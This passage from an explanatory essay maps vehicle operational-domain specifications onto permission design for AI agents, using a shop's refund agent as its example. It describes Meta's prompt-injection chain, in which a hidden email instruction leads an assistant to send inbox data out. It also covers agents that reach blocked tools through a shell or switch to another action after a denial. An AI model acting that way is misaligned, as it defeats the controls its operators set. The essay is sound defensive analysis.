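| Payouts | Send the shop's balance to its bank | No |
| Customer records | Read, change or delete stored details | No |
| Settings | Change the shop's bank account, or create new access keys | No |

The settings are especially dangerous because an agent that can create access keys could make one with wider permissions, and the new key might keep working after the shop restricts the old one.

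ASAM's strict tree helps explain what is wrong with the sentence. A partial refund is a type of refund, so a rule about refunds makes sense for it. Changing the shop's bank account isn't a type of refund or payment, and the sentence covers it only because it is in the same system. The shop should therefore permit kinds of action, such as looking up a payment and refunding one. The split between attributes and parameters is useful too. Whether the agent may issue refunds is a yes-or-no attribute, and the £100 limit is a parameter. A payments key that only allows refunds doesn't set that limit.

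This repair takes more work. If the payments interface has 40 operations, the shop makes 40 decisions instead of one, and any job that needs an operation missing from the list will stop until somebody adds it. The shop could shorten the list with exceptions, such as "everything under payments except charging cards", but readers would then have to know the whole branch to understand the rule.

The shop also has to decide where new operations belong. ISO's draft requires anyone who extends the taxonomy to place the new attribute correctly and justify the placement. Suppose the payments company introduces refunds to a different card from the one that paid. If the shop files this under "refunds", the agent inherits permission to use it, and a thief who has taken over a customer's email account could ask for a refund to their own card. The shop would do better to create a separate entry for refunds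 to the original card and permit only that.

### One database with three ways in

In a tree, every entry has one parent, so excluding the parent also excludes everything below it. In software, an item often has several parents. For example, the shop's order interface might hide customers' home addresses from the refund agent. But the agent might also have a shell (a tool for running commands) so that it can read the server's error logs, and the shell would let it query the order database directly. It might also be able to read a copy of the database in a backup folder. The addresses would then have three parents, the order interface, the shell and the backup, and the shop would have blocked only the first.

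PAS 1883 also has two places for a blocked satellite signal, but the vehicle can't choose between them the way an agent can. For example, if the order interface doesn't provide an address that the agent seems to need, the agent may try the shell.

The shop could adopt a general rule for entries with several parents, but neither of the obvious rules works well. If access through any one parent is enough, the most permissive parent determines what the agent can reach. If every parent has to allow access, the shop can't ban the agent from the backup without also blocking the orders it needs to read.

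A better fix is to attach the limit to the data. The shop can create a database account that can't read addresses and make both the order interface and the shell use it for the agent's requests. This takes some engineering because an interface often uses its own powerful account for everyone's requests. The backup needs separate protection because the live database's rules don't apply to copies. The shop can encrypt it and keep the key away from the agent, though it then has another key to manage. Keeping the agent out of the backup could also prevent a second refund, since last night's copy still lists the kettle as paid for even though the shop refunded it this morning.

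Tools that can start other tools are harder to deal with. The harness lists the shell and the payments tool side by side, and the shop might allow the shell but block the payments tool. If the payments key is stored on the server, though, the agent can use the shell to send its own request to the payments company, so allowing the shell also allows payments. The World Economic Forum's rule for agents that call each other limits a request to the permissions they share, but it doesn't help here because the payments company sees only a valid key and can't tell who is using it.

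To know what access a tool gives an agent, the shop has to list everything the tool can start or reach, then everything those things can reach, and so on. The list is short for a tool that only looks up orders, but it has no clear end for a shell, because the agent can write a new program and run it. The practical alternative is to restrict the machine the shell runs on, by keeping keys off it and blocking network connections except to approved addresses. Somebody then has to maintain the list of addresses, and legitimate work will fail whenever it is out of date.

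The refund agent doesn't need a shell to issue refunds, so the shop could avoid the need for isolation by giving it a tool that only reads the error logs. An agent that writes and tests software usually does need a shell, so its operator has to isolate the shell or accept that permission to use it covers whatever the machine can reach.

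## What happens to anything the specification does not mention

The Capri trial's ODD has no entry for fog, the kind of gap that a general rule for unmentioned conditions would fill. In restrictive mode, anything the specification doesn't mention is outside the domain, while permissive mode includes anything in the taxonomy unless the specification excludes it.

The Capri vehicle's ODD does not mention fog, fallen leaves or speed, so either rule would have given the vehicle a strange domain. In permissive mode, it could run in fog and over fallen leaves, whether or not anyone had tested it in those conditions. In restrictive mode, it would have to stop for both, and strictly speaking it could never start, because the ODD lists no permitted speed.

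### One pair of words at two levels

ASAM applies the words "permissive" and "restrictive" both to single statements and to whole specifications. The statement "motorways are suitable" is permissive, and "T-junctions are unsuitable" is restrictive. The mode of the whole specification determines whether anything that no statement covers is allowed. A restrictive specification excludes it, so the author has to list whatever is allowed, and most of the statements are permissive.

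Everyday usage makes this harder to follow. ASAM points out that a lawyer would call "the court allows act x" permissive, but in an ODD that kind of sentence is typical of restrictive mode. Specialists also mix up the senses. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from which ASAM took the distinction, defines a restrictive ODD as a list of what is allowed, then on the same page gives "Motorways only" as an example of permissive language. The paper, which ASAM also quotes on hierarchies, comes from the MUSICC project. The Catapult and the UK's Department for Transport led the project, which was meant for regulators, according to Connected Places Catapult's *Multi User Scenario Catalogue for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*.

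ASAM illustrates the difference between the modes with a blank specification and a small taxonomy of urban roads, lane widths, traffic and four kinds of weather. The blank specification allows everything in the taxonomy in permissive mode and nothing in restrictive mode. An ODD in ASAM's proposed format therefore needs to contain only the mode and a reference to the taxonomy.

A blank permissive specification with PAS 1883 as its taxonomy would imply that the vehicle can cope with ice, floods and volcanic ash. ASAM recommends stating numerical limits in either mode, because a permissive ODD with no entry for lane width implies that the vehicle fits into a lane 1.5 m wide.

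In restrictive mode, a specification excludes everything it does not mention, so it can exclude too much by accident. ASAM's example of a restrictive ODD allows motorways, rules out junctions and mentions nothing else. The line about junctions is redundant because the mode already excludes them. A more serious problem is that the example does not mention light. Since it is always either day or night, the vehicle would never be inside its ODD. The example is only a sketch, but a real restrictive ODD has to list at least one acceptable value for every attribute that, like light, always has a value.

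### The cloud burst

ASAM distinguishes three cases, which come out like this:

| The condition is | Restrictive specification | Permissive specification |
|---|---|---|
| Named in a statement | Inside or outside, as the statement says | Inside or outside, as the statement says |
| In the taxonomy, but not named | Outside | Inside |
| Not in the taxonomy | Outside, even if somebody adds it later | Outside, but inside once somebody adds it |

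The last row matters most, and ASAM illustrates it with rain. Its example taxonomy has four kinds of rainfall: low, medium, heavy and thunder storm. Suppose two manufacturers have vehicles that can handle low and medium rain. If one writes a restrictive ODD that lists "low" and "medium" as suitable, and the other writes a permissive ODD that lists "heavy" and "thunder storm" as unsuitable, the two domains are identical.

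Then somebody adds a fifth kind of rainfall, "cloud burst", to the taxonomy. The restrictive ODD excludes it, but the permissive ODD includes it, so under the permissive ODD the vehicle may drive in a cloud burst even though it may not drive in heavy rain. Nobody has edited the permissive ODD, and a person who rereads it will find no error in any line. Its author couldn't have ruled out cloud bursts in advance, because an ODD can exclude only terms that its taxonomy defines.

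The restrictive author is safe only because the list was specific. If it had said "rainfall", the new entry would have inherited the permission.

Connected Places Catapult suggests a partial remedy, which is to include an entry called "other" at each level of the taxonomy. A permissive author could then exclude "other rainfall", which would cover cloud bursts until they got their own entry. Somebody would then have to add the exclusion to the new entry.

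The Catapult disagrees with ASAM about one cell of the table, which covers conditions missing from the taxonomy when the domain is permissive. ASAM puts such a condition outside the domain, while the Catapult marks it "Undefined". The difference may be small on the road, because software can't check for a condition that has no entry, and the vehicle may drive on either way.

### Why restrictive is the usual recommendation

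The MUSICC argument for restrictive definitions is that engineers are unlikely to have designed a system for conditions they didn't foresee. Restrictive mode puts those conditions outside the domain, which fits SAE International's definition of an ODD, while permissive mode leaves their status unclear.

The rule that anything unlisted is outside the domain can't be quite right. Every real road has features that no taxonomy lists, such as the colour of the front doors, so under this rule no vehicle could drive anywhere. Somebody still has to judge which unlisted features matter, and the argument for the rule works for those.

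In computer security, the same idea has been called the principle of fail-safe defaults since 1975, ten years after E. Glaser suggested it. A system that follows it refuses access unless a rule grants it. One reason is that when an administrator forgets to grant a permission, somebody can't do their work and complains. If the administrator instead forgets to forbid something, everything appears to work, and the gap may stay open until someone exploits it.

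Connected Places Catapult also gives the best argument against relying on the mode. It imagines a taxonomy of 26 features, A to Z. A restrictive author allows the 23 features from C to Y, while a permissive author prohibits A, B and Z. A search for suitable test scenarios returns the same ones for both. If someone adds a 27th feature, scenarios that contain it drop out of the restrictive author's search but stay in the permissive author's. Nobody then tests the restrictive author's vehicle on a feature it may well meet. The Catapult concludes that neither mode is likely to prevent errors when a taxonomy changes. It recommends tying each ODD to one version of the taxonomy and building a tool that shows authors what a new version would change.

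Version control is good advice in either mode, but mistakenly allowing a condition is worse than missing a test scenario. Testers can make up for a missing scenario by deliberately testing outside the domain, which ISO calls important in any case. There is no similar remedy when a vehicle enters a cloudburst because its ODD allows it.

ASAM recommends restrictive mode for the specification as a whole, but accepts that permissive mode can be useful for a wide domain. The specification for a vehicle that can drive almost anywhere except on dirt roads needs one line in permissive mode and perhaps hundreds in restrictive mode. ISO 34503 has a clause on the choice of mode.

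### Allow, deny or ask

Software permissions have the same two modes, an allowlist of what an agent may do and a denylist of what it may not. Some systems build in a default. The policy language Cedar, for example, refuses any request that no rule permits.

Coding agents usually combine an allowlist with a denylist and send operations on neither list to an evaluator. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) describes this arrangement for agents that work through a terminal. The denylist blocks dangerous operations, and the allowlist lets harmless ones run without interruption. The evaluator is usually the user and sometimes another language model. Because the evaluator can approve operations that aren't on the allowlist, the allowlist doesn't set the boundary of what the agent may do.

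ASAM requires a yes-or-no answer for every condition. A vehicle in traffic can't wait for someone to decide whether a cloudburst is allowed, but an agent can usually wait for a decision before it runs a command.

According to Anthropic's 2026 documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match decides, even if a later match is narrower. If the shop denied every payments tool and allowed the one that looks up a payment, the lookup would stay blocked. To make the lookup available, the shop would have to allow it and leave the other payments tools to the default.

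Other makers order their rules differently. Docker's *Permissions* puts allow rules before ask rules, so Docker's software would run a call that matched one of each, while Claude Code would ask the user first.

When no rule matches a call in Claude Code, the result depends on the session's mode:

| Mode | A call that no rule matches | Counterpart for a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | The harness refuses anything it would otherwise ask about | Restrictive |
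| Manual | The harness asks a person, except about some calls that only read | None |
| Auto | A classifier, itself a language model, decides about most calls | None |
| Bypass permissions | The harness runs it | Permissive |

The rules are weighted towards caution. A deny rule can cover every tool from every outside service the user has connected, but an allow rule has to name the service.

### A new tool in the shop

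Suppose the payments company adds a tool that issues gift vouchers. If the shop's denylist bans only card charges, payouts and changes to settings, the refund agent can issue vouchers as soon as the tool appears. The £100 limit doesn't apply because it covers only refunds. This is the same problem as the cloud burst, and it will probably happen more often in software, because a supplier can add a tool in an afternoon, while a standards committee takes years to revise a taxonomy.

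If the shop instead refuses every tool that isn't on an allowlist, the agent can't issue vouchers until somebody adds the new voucher tool. This works only if the list names tools individually. Claude Code also accepts a rule that allows every tool from a named service, and that rule would allow the voucher tool too.

Denylists also fail when there are several ways to do the same thing, as with the shop's order database. *One Goal, Many Commands* studies this weakness. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form the agent usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The company had the same problem when it listed the allow rules too broad to keep in auto mode, and it concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that any such list will be incomplete.

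But the case for allowlists is a little weaker for agents than for older software. Fail-safe defaults rely on somebody noticing a wrongful refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes agents looking for another route when a person denies a request. If the refund agent can't issue a £10 voucher, it may refund £10 instead, and the shop may never learn that its allowlist is out of date.

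### What a strict list costs

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) measures how much legitimate work an allowlist blocks. The researchers drew up a plan for each task and allowed only the tools in it. On 76 test tasks, the allowlist blocked 16.2% of the harmless ones, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 24%. The plans covered 91.5% of the calls that agents made when nobody was attacking them, but they covered every call in only 84.9% of runs, and one missing tool can be enough to stop a task.

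About 10% of attacks still succeeded with the allowlist in place. A stricter audit reduced that rate by 7 percentage points but raised the share of harmless tasks it flagged by 24 points.

The shop would probably lose less than 16% of its work, because its agent does one job and staff can write one list and correct it over a few weeks. An agent that accepts any request needs a new list for each one, as in the experiment.

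How much legitimate work a rule blocks also depends on what it restricts. *NOMOS* (2026) tests rules under which an agent may act only on things the user has named. These rules block legitimate work when the agent has to find its target by reading, because they treat a target the agent properly discovered the same as one an attacker planted. The refund agent finds most payments by looking up orders, so such a rule could block much of what it does.

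A shop could vet each new tool before deciding, but vetting involves the same trade-off. *ToolGuardian* (2026) compares several policies that admit a tool, admit it with restrictions, or reject it. When the policies had the most information about each tool, none of them admitted any harmless tool without restrictions. A simple set of rules rejected all eight malicious tools but also blocked more of the harmless ones. Useful tools often have powerful functions, so a good administrative tool can look much like a dangerous one from its description.

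### Requests that nobody reads

Asking a person about an unlisted tool seems to avoid both problems, since the tool is neither blocked automatically nor allowed without review. Claude Code normally worked this way for a while. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described asking about every file change and shell command as a safe default, but one that prevents people from leaving a large task to run unattended.

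Asking users to approve any action the specification doesn't mention is safe only if they read the requests. After too many requests, people tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports concerning agents and file systems, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do.

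Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show whether users review requests carefully, because a careful person would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests they pay more attention to plans, though they may reject a plan because it is unhelpful rather than dangerous.

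An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

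The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. People who approve everything quickly may also reach 50 requests more often, which would exaggerate the decline. And Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these factors to explain easily.

Fatigue also leads users to change the lists themselves. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command outright and another 43% whose rules had nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. Exasperated users can therefore turn a cautious default into a permissive one. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against reading repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may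 reflect tiredness or a deadline.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action.

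Fewer approval requests don't necessarily mean less supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to supervise by watching the agent work instead of approving each action.

### Choosing a default for the refund agent

Course slides from UT Austin distinguish what a permission system lets an agent touch from when the agent must ask. Prompt fatigue comes from the asking, so the shop can set a restrictive default for what the agent can touch. If it gives the agent only the few tools it needs, nobody has to approve uses of the voucher tool, because the agent doesn't have it. The shop can then require approval only in a few serious cases, such as refunds over £100, and staff who get three requests a day will probably read them.

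Conditions are harder to specify than tools because an email has endless properties, from its tone to its attachments, and the shop can't list acceptable values for all of them. The shop's envelope doesn't mention language, for example, so restrictive mode excludes emails in English as well as Polish. The shop would do better to choose the attributes that matter, list the values it has tested for each, and send emails with any other value to staff. If English is the only language listed, an email in Polish goes to staff. An email that differs in some way nobody thought to list will still get through, whichever mode the shop has chosen.

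## Separate limits and limits that depend on each other

A shop that lists the tested values for each attribute sets every limit separately: emails in English, refunds up to £100, a payments interface that replies within 10 seconds. PAS 1883 includes sample domains as checklists of this kind, with a row for each attribute. It also includes text versions, which can add exceptions that connect one attribute to another.

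Khastgir describes the same imaginary vehicle in a checklist and in text. In the checklist, motorways, A-roads and B-roads each get a "yes". The text allows the same roads but excludes motorways in rainfall. The checklist has no row for rain, and adding one wouldn't help, because "motorways: yes" and "rain: yes" would together allow the vehicle onto motorways in the rain. Khastgir acknowledges that a table is easy to complete but may not capture such dependencies.

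Speed can depend on the weather in the same way. In another of Khastgir's examples, a vehicle may travel at 70 mph when it's dry but only 40 mph when it's raining. ASAM has a similar example, in which a limit of 80 km/h falls to 40 km/h in heavy fog. These are conditional limits, because the limit on one attribute depends on the value of another.

### How many domains a checklist can describe

A checklist gives the allowed values for each attribute, and the vehicle is inside its domain when every attribute has an allowed value. If R is the set of allowed roads and W is the set of allowed weather conditions, the domain contains every pairing of a road from R with a weather condition from W. This is called the product of the two sets and is written R × W.

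Khastgir's vehicle doesn't fit this pattern:

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Inside | Outside |
| A-road | Inside | Inside |
| B-road | Inside | Inside |

Five of the six combinations of road type and weather are inside the domain. Separate limits on road type and weather can allow one, two, three, four or six combinations, but not five. A checklist of separate limits therefore has to either allow wet motorways or exclude conditions the vehicle can handle. Excluding motorways leaves four combinations, and excluding rain leaves three.

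A domain needs a condition if swapping values between two allowed combinations can produce one that is not allowed, which never happens when the limits are separate. Here, a dry motorway and a wet A-road are both inside the domain, but swapping the weather produces a wet motorway, which is outside.

Most possible domains fail this check. Suppose there are three road types and three levels of rain (none, light and heavy). An author can choose 2³ − 1 = 7 non-empty sets of roads and 7 non-empty sets of rain levels, so a checklist can describe 7 × 7 = 49 domains. But the nine combinations of road and rain form 2⁹ − 1 = 511 non-empty sets, so a checklist can describe fewer than 10% of them. With a third attribute that also has three values, a checklist can describe 343 domains out of more than 134 million.

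These figures exaggerate the problem, because many of the 511 sets make no engineering sense, such as one that allows motorways only in heavy rain. It is fairer to assume that a vehicle that can handle heavy rain on a type of road can also handle lighter rain there. Whoever defines the domain then picks the heaviest acceptable rain for each road type, or excludes that road type, which gives 4³ − 1 = 63 domains. A checklist can describe 7 × 3 = 21 of them, so two thirds still need a condition.

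Authors can get around this by writing several checklists, such as one for dry weather and one for rain. Enough checklists can describe any finite domain, since each one can describe a single combination of conditions. But the lists have to stay separate. ASAM combines a motorway domain, which allows up to 130 km/h in sunny weather only, with an urban domain, which allows 50 km/h in sun or rain. The combined version ties each speed limit to its road type and allows rain only on urban roads. Simply merging the entries would allow 130 km/h on a wet city street.

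### The refund limit when the fraud check is down

Suppose the shop uses an outside service to check refund requests for fraud. The shop would let the agent refund up to £100 normally, but only £20 when the service is down. Separate limits can't express this. If the limit is always £100, a thief can claim the full amount when the service is down. If it's always £20, the customer with the £38 kettle has to wait for a member of staff even when the service is working.

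The shop could also stop all refunds whenever the service is down, which a checklist can express. If outages total ten minutes a month, this causes almost no disruption and the shop doesn't need a conditional limit, but one is probably worth adding if the service fails every Saturday afternoon.

The wording of the condition also matters, but only when the harness can't tell whether the fraud check is working. In that case, "Up to £100, but £20 if the fraud check is down" leaves the higher limit in place, while "Up to £20, but £100 if the fraud check has cleared this refund" applies the lower one. Khastgir's speed example has the same problem, because it covers rain and no rain but not a broken rain sensor.

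### Meta's Rule of Two

A widely discussed conditional limit for agents comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year. It is intended to limit the damage from prompt injection. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse such attacks, an agent should have "no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
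- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in one session shouldn't work autonomously. Meta requires supervision in that case, through human approval or another reliable check.

The rule is meant to interrupt a chain of events. In Meta's example, a spam email contains a hidden instruction (A) that leads an email assistant to collect the private contents of the inbox (B) and send them to the attacker (C). Removing any one of the properties breaks the chain.

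Three yes-or-no properties have eight combinations, and the rule allows seven of them without supervision. A checklist can't describe those seven because each row allows either one value or both, so the number of allowed combinations is always 1, 2, 4 or 8. The most permissive checklist that complies with the rule allows four combinations and bans one property outright.

That would be a serious restriction for a company with several kinds of agent. Meta describes a travel assistant with properties A and B, a web research assistant with A and C, and a coding agent with B and C. Banning any one property would rule out two of these three agents.

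The shop's refund agent has all three properties, since it reads emails from strangers, can access orders and payments, and sends money and messages. Under Meta's rule, somebody would have to supervise it. The shop could instead split the work into two sessions. The first would read the email and produce only an order number and a reason from a fixed list, such as "arrived broken". The harness would check the number and reason and pass them to a new session, which would look up the order and issue the refund without seeing the email. A customer could still falsely claim that an item arrived broken, but couldn't pass hidden instructions to the session that issues refunds.

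Simon Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers*. His earlier "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication covers only data theft. Meta's rule also covers changes of state, so it applies when an attacker gets an agent to delete records or make payments.

Willison soon objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled the combination of A and C "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrustworthy text and can change things may do harm even without access to anything private. Meta changed the label to "lower risk" and explained that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can't change anything important.

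If Meta had banned this pair as well, six combinations would have remained, which a checklist still could not produce. Property B would have become irrelevant, because the rule would ban every agent with both A and C, whatever it could access. This simpler rule would also have excluded Meta's own web research assistant. Meta's reply is reasonable, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what counts as sensitive.

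"Change state" is also unclear. Suppose one session reads a customer's email and writes a note, and a later session with access to payments reads the note. If nobody counts the note as an untrustworthy input, each session seems to comply with the rule, yet an instruction in the email can still reach the payments system. Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, so even if the rule were clearer, an agent that complies could still refund the wrong amount.

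A year later, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applied the rule to Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. Operators can set separate limits on the tools an agent may use, the secrets and permissions it receives, and the network addresses it can reach. Because these limits are set separately, somebody still has to check which combination each session ends up with.

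### Limits that depend on order

Meta allows an agent to change from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web with external communication switched on, then lose that communication before it opens internal systems. The change has to be one-way because, although both configurations are allowed, an agent that regained communication after opening the internal systems could send out what it had read.

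A checklist can't express a limit that depends on what an agent has already done, and neither can a text with exceptions if it describes only present conditions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. Each step is harmless alone, but together they may leak private data. Ordinary access control usually considers only who is acting and what type of action they want to take, so an agent with permission for both steps can perform them in any order.

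Vehicle domains mostly avoid this problem by recording the effects of past events as present conditions. For example, a road stays wet after the rain stops, and PAS 1883 has an entry for wet roads. An author can therefore limit speed on a wet road without writing a rule about earlier rain.

Software can use the same method. For a stateful rule, the harness keeps a few facts about the session and updates them after each tool call. Kaptein and colleagues suggest recording the most sensitive data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and how many steps the agent has taken. A limit on the order of actions then becomes a conditional limit, such as "if the agent has read private data, it may not send external messages." They report no experiments but give eight example policies. Three, including a limit on working hours, don't depend on what the agent has done, so the harness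 can check them before the agent starts. The other five depend on earlier steps, and Kaptein and colleagues argue that the harness can check these from a short record instead of rereading the whole session each time.

The simple rule about private data would stop the refund agent from doing its job, because it has to read an order before it replies to the customer. The harness would need to record whose orders the agent has read in the session, and allow a reply only if they all belong to that customer.

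Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built and tested a system that enforces rules of this kind. One rule requires a retail agent to identify the customer before it opens an order. The identification must have succeeded, and the order must exist and belong to that customer. The system keeps a record of every tool call and its result. When the model proposes a new call, the system adds it to the record and checks whether all the rules still hold. If they don't, the model has to produce a different call.

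On retail and airline tasks without this system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. With it, both complied 100% of the time and completed slightly more tasks. Newer models may comply more often unaided, but a shop that enforces a rule in software doesn't have to rely on the model to follow it.

The 100% refers to the rules as the researchers formalised them, which may differ from what the shop meant. For example, the shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal version accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, without checking whether the card exists or who owns it, though the refund tool may check this itself.

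*AgentGuardian* (2026) describes a system that learns the allowed order of tool calls from logs of the agent's earlier work. Its policies combine separate limits, such as permitted files and working hours, with a graph of which tool may follow which. The shop doesn't have to write the order by hand, but the system would presumably block a legitimate sequence that never appeared in the logs and allow a bad one that did.

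Stateful rules also depend on a complete record. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that checks on an agent's history work only for the calls that the monitoring software observes. If the refund agent reads the order database through a shell that the harness doesn't monitor, the record will show no private reads.

Timing can cause errors too. Zhou and Zhang describe one system that keeps a session's history and budgets, but its guarantee applies only when the system decides on requests one at a time. Suppose the agent asks for two £60 refunds on the same order at the same moment. If the harness checks both before it records either, it approves both because each is below the £100 limit, and the customer receives £120.

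### The cost of testing combinations

Each new condition increases the number of combinations that could go wrong, which was one reason Hunter and colleagues rejected the ODD for railways. According to research on software testing, testers rarely need to try every combination, which partly answers this objection.

In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) base their method on what they call the interaction rule, which states that most software failures depend on one or two factors and progressively fewer depend on three or more. In a NASA database application, 67% of failures depended on only one value, 93% on at most two, and 98% on at most three. Across the systems they studied, no failure depended on more than six.

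Testers can therefore aim to cover every combination of a few factors instead of all of them. This takes few tests because each test covers many small combinations at once. For ten yes-or-no settings, 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three. A panel with 34 switches can be set in about 17 billion ways, but 33 tests cover every combination of positions for any three switches, and 85 cover every combination for any four.

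The savings are smaller when attributes have many values. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of an access policy that lets employees enter from 9 to 5 on weekdays, employees with a special code enter at any time, and auditors enter from 9 to 5 on any day. With eight test times, seven days and three yes-or-no attributes, there are 448 combinations. Covering every pair of values takes 56 tests, since each time has to appear with each day, and covering every group of four values takes 224, half the total.

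In general, the number of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of attributes, v is the number of values each can have, and t is the number of attributes that interact. Adding another attribute to a domain therefore requires few extra tests, while covering limits that depend on four or five attributes at once requires many more.

Exceptions also complicate the choice of tests. If motorways in rain are outside the domain, deleting every test that includes them may also remove the only test of some other pair, such as motorways at night. Kuhn and colleagues recommend giving the exceptions to the program that generates the tests, so that it can cover the remaining pairs with other tests. The tester should still try motorways in rain separately, to check that the vehicle will not operate there.

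For the refund agent, these methods work best on the harness, which is ordinary software. The shop could test the conditional refund limit with amounts a penny below, exactly at and a penny above both £20 and £100, each with the fraud check working and with it down, for 12 tests in total. Stateful rules can also be practical to test. Five tools allow nearly ten million sequences of ten calls, but if the harness's decisions depend on three yes-or-no facts, there are only eight states to test. The shop also has to test that each call updates those facts correctly.

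Testing the model itself is harder. It may respond differently to the same email on different occasions, so one successful run proves little. If the shop wanted 300 error-free runs for each of 13 tests, it would need 3,900 runs. An email also has no fixed list of factors to combine. The interaction rule may not hold for language models, because the evidence for it comes from conventional software such as browsers, servers and medical devices. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls covering every group of four to six factors "effectively exhaustive", but says this can't guarantee finding every defect.

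### Keeping the conditions readable

People also have to read these rules, and even specialists make mistakes when writing them. One of ASAM's sketches of the fog rule bans speeds above 40 km/h in heavy fog, as intended, but the next line allows lower speeds "except when" there is heavy fog. Read literally, the two lines ban the vehicle from driving in heavy fog at all.

*AgentGuardian* includes a file rule meant to limit an agent to text files in two folders. But the printed pattern also contains an alternative that matches any path, so the agent could read text files anywhere below its starting folder. The explanation beside the rule does not reveal this.

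Authors also have to find the dependencies before they can write them down. Khastgir advises developers to consider the combined effect of weather conditions, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze, but doesn't list the combinations that matter. The Capri checklist has 44 rows, which form 946 pairs, and nobody is likely to consider every pair carefully. It makes more sense to start with pairs that affect the same sensor or payment.

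Khastgir's text version suggests a practical layout, with the separate limits first and the exceptions under their own heading. The shop could keep most of its envelope as a checklist and list the fraud-check rule and the rule about replies underneath. Beside each exception, it could put an example that a new employee can understand and a tester can run, such as "£38 refund, fraud check down: send to staff".

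## Machine-readable domain formats and permission policy languages

A new employee can follow a checklist with a few exceptions, but an agent's harness can't act on it until someone translates it into code, and two programmers may translate the same sentence into different limits. To prevent this, vehicle engineers and security engineers have designed languages meant to give each line one exact meaning. Domain formats such as ASAM OpenODD describe operating conditions, and policy languages such as Cedar describe permissions.

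### How OpenODD represents a domain

ISO 34503 offers structured English for people, while ASAM designed OpenODD mainly for computers, though people can read it too. OpenODD provides a format but no list of attributes, and Shakeri notes that ASAM doesn't intend to develop another taxonomy. For example, someone defining a domain might take "rainfall" from ISO's list and use OpenODD to limit it.

In its concept paper, ASAM compares an ODD specification to a database query. If a table had a row for every possible situation, such as "motorway, dry, 90 km/h", the ODD would be the rows that the query returns.

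Every situation is either inside or outside, even when the evidence is less clear. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, get to a yes or no by way of a score. Instead of asking experts to write limits, they start from recorded conditions that belong to the domain. Each record gives a new condition x a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer x is to the record. They combine the scores like this:

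α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

The condition is inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. If two records give scores of 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest give almost nothing, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the condition is inside, although neither record would have been enough alone. A program can calculate this easily, but a city council given such a domain would have no list of limits to read.

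Because an ODD is a set of situations, engineers can also combine ODDs as sets. In one of ASAM's examples, one ODD excludes storms, a second allows no more than light rain, and a third excludes snow. A vehicle that must satisfy all three is limited to their intersection, the situations that all three allow. Their union, the situations that at least one allows, would include a dry storm, because it meets the limits on rain and snow. One of ASAM's sketches labels the intersection a union, which correctly describes the combined list of rules but not the set of situations they allow.

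The concept paper presented trial versions of two notations, one modeled on OpenSCENARIO 2, a language for describing test scenarios, and the other using keywords such as SUITABLE and UNSUITABLE. ASAM began work on the standard in August 2022 and released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025. The core of the standard is a data model that defines the parts of a specification and how they connect, without tying them to a file format. ASAM maps this model to YAML (a text format that nests settings by indentation), tables such as spreadsheets, and the OpenSCENARIO language. A test engineer could write a domain in YAML and convert it into a spreadsheet for a regulator. The model also covers target and current operational domains, so a town and a vehicle can use the same format.

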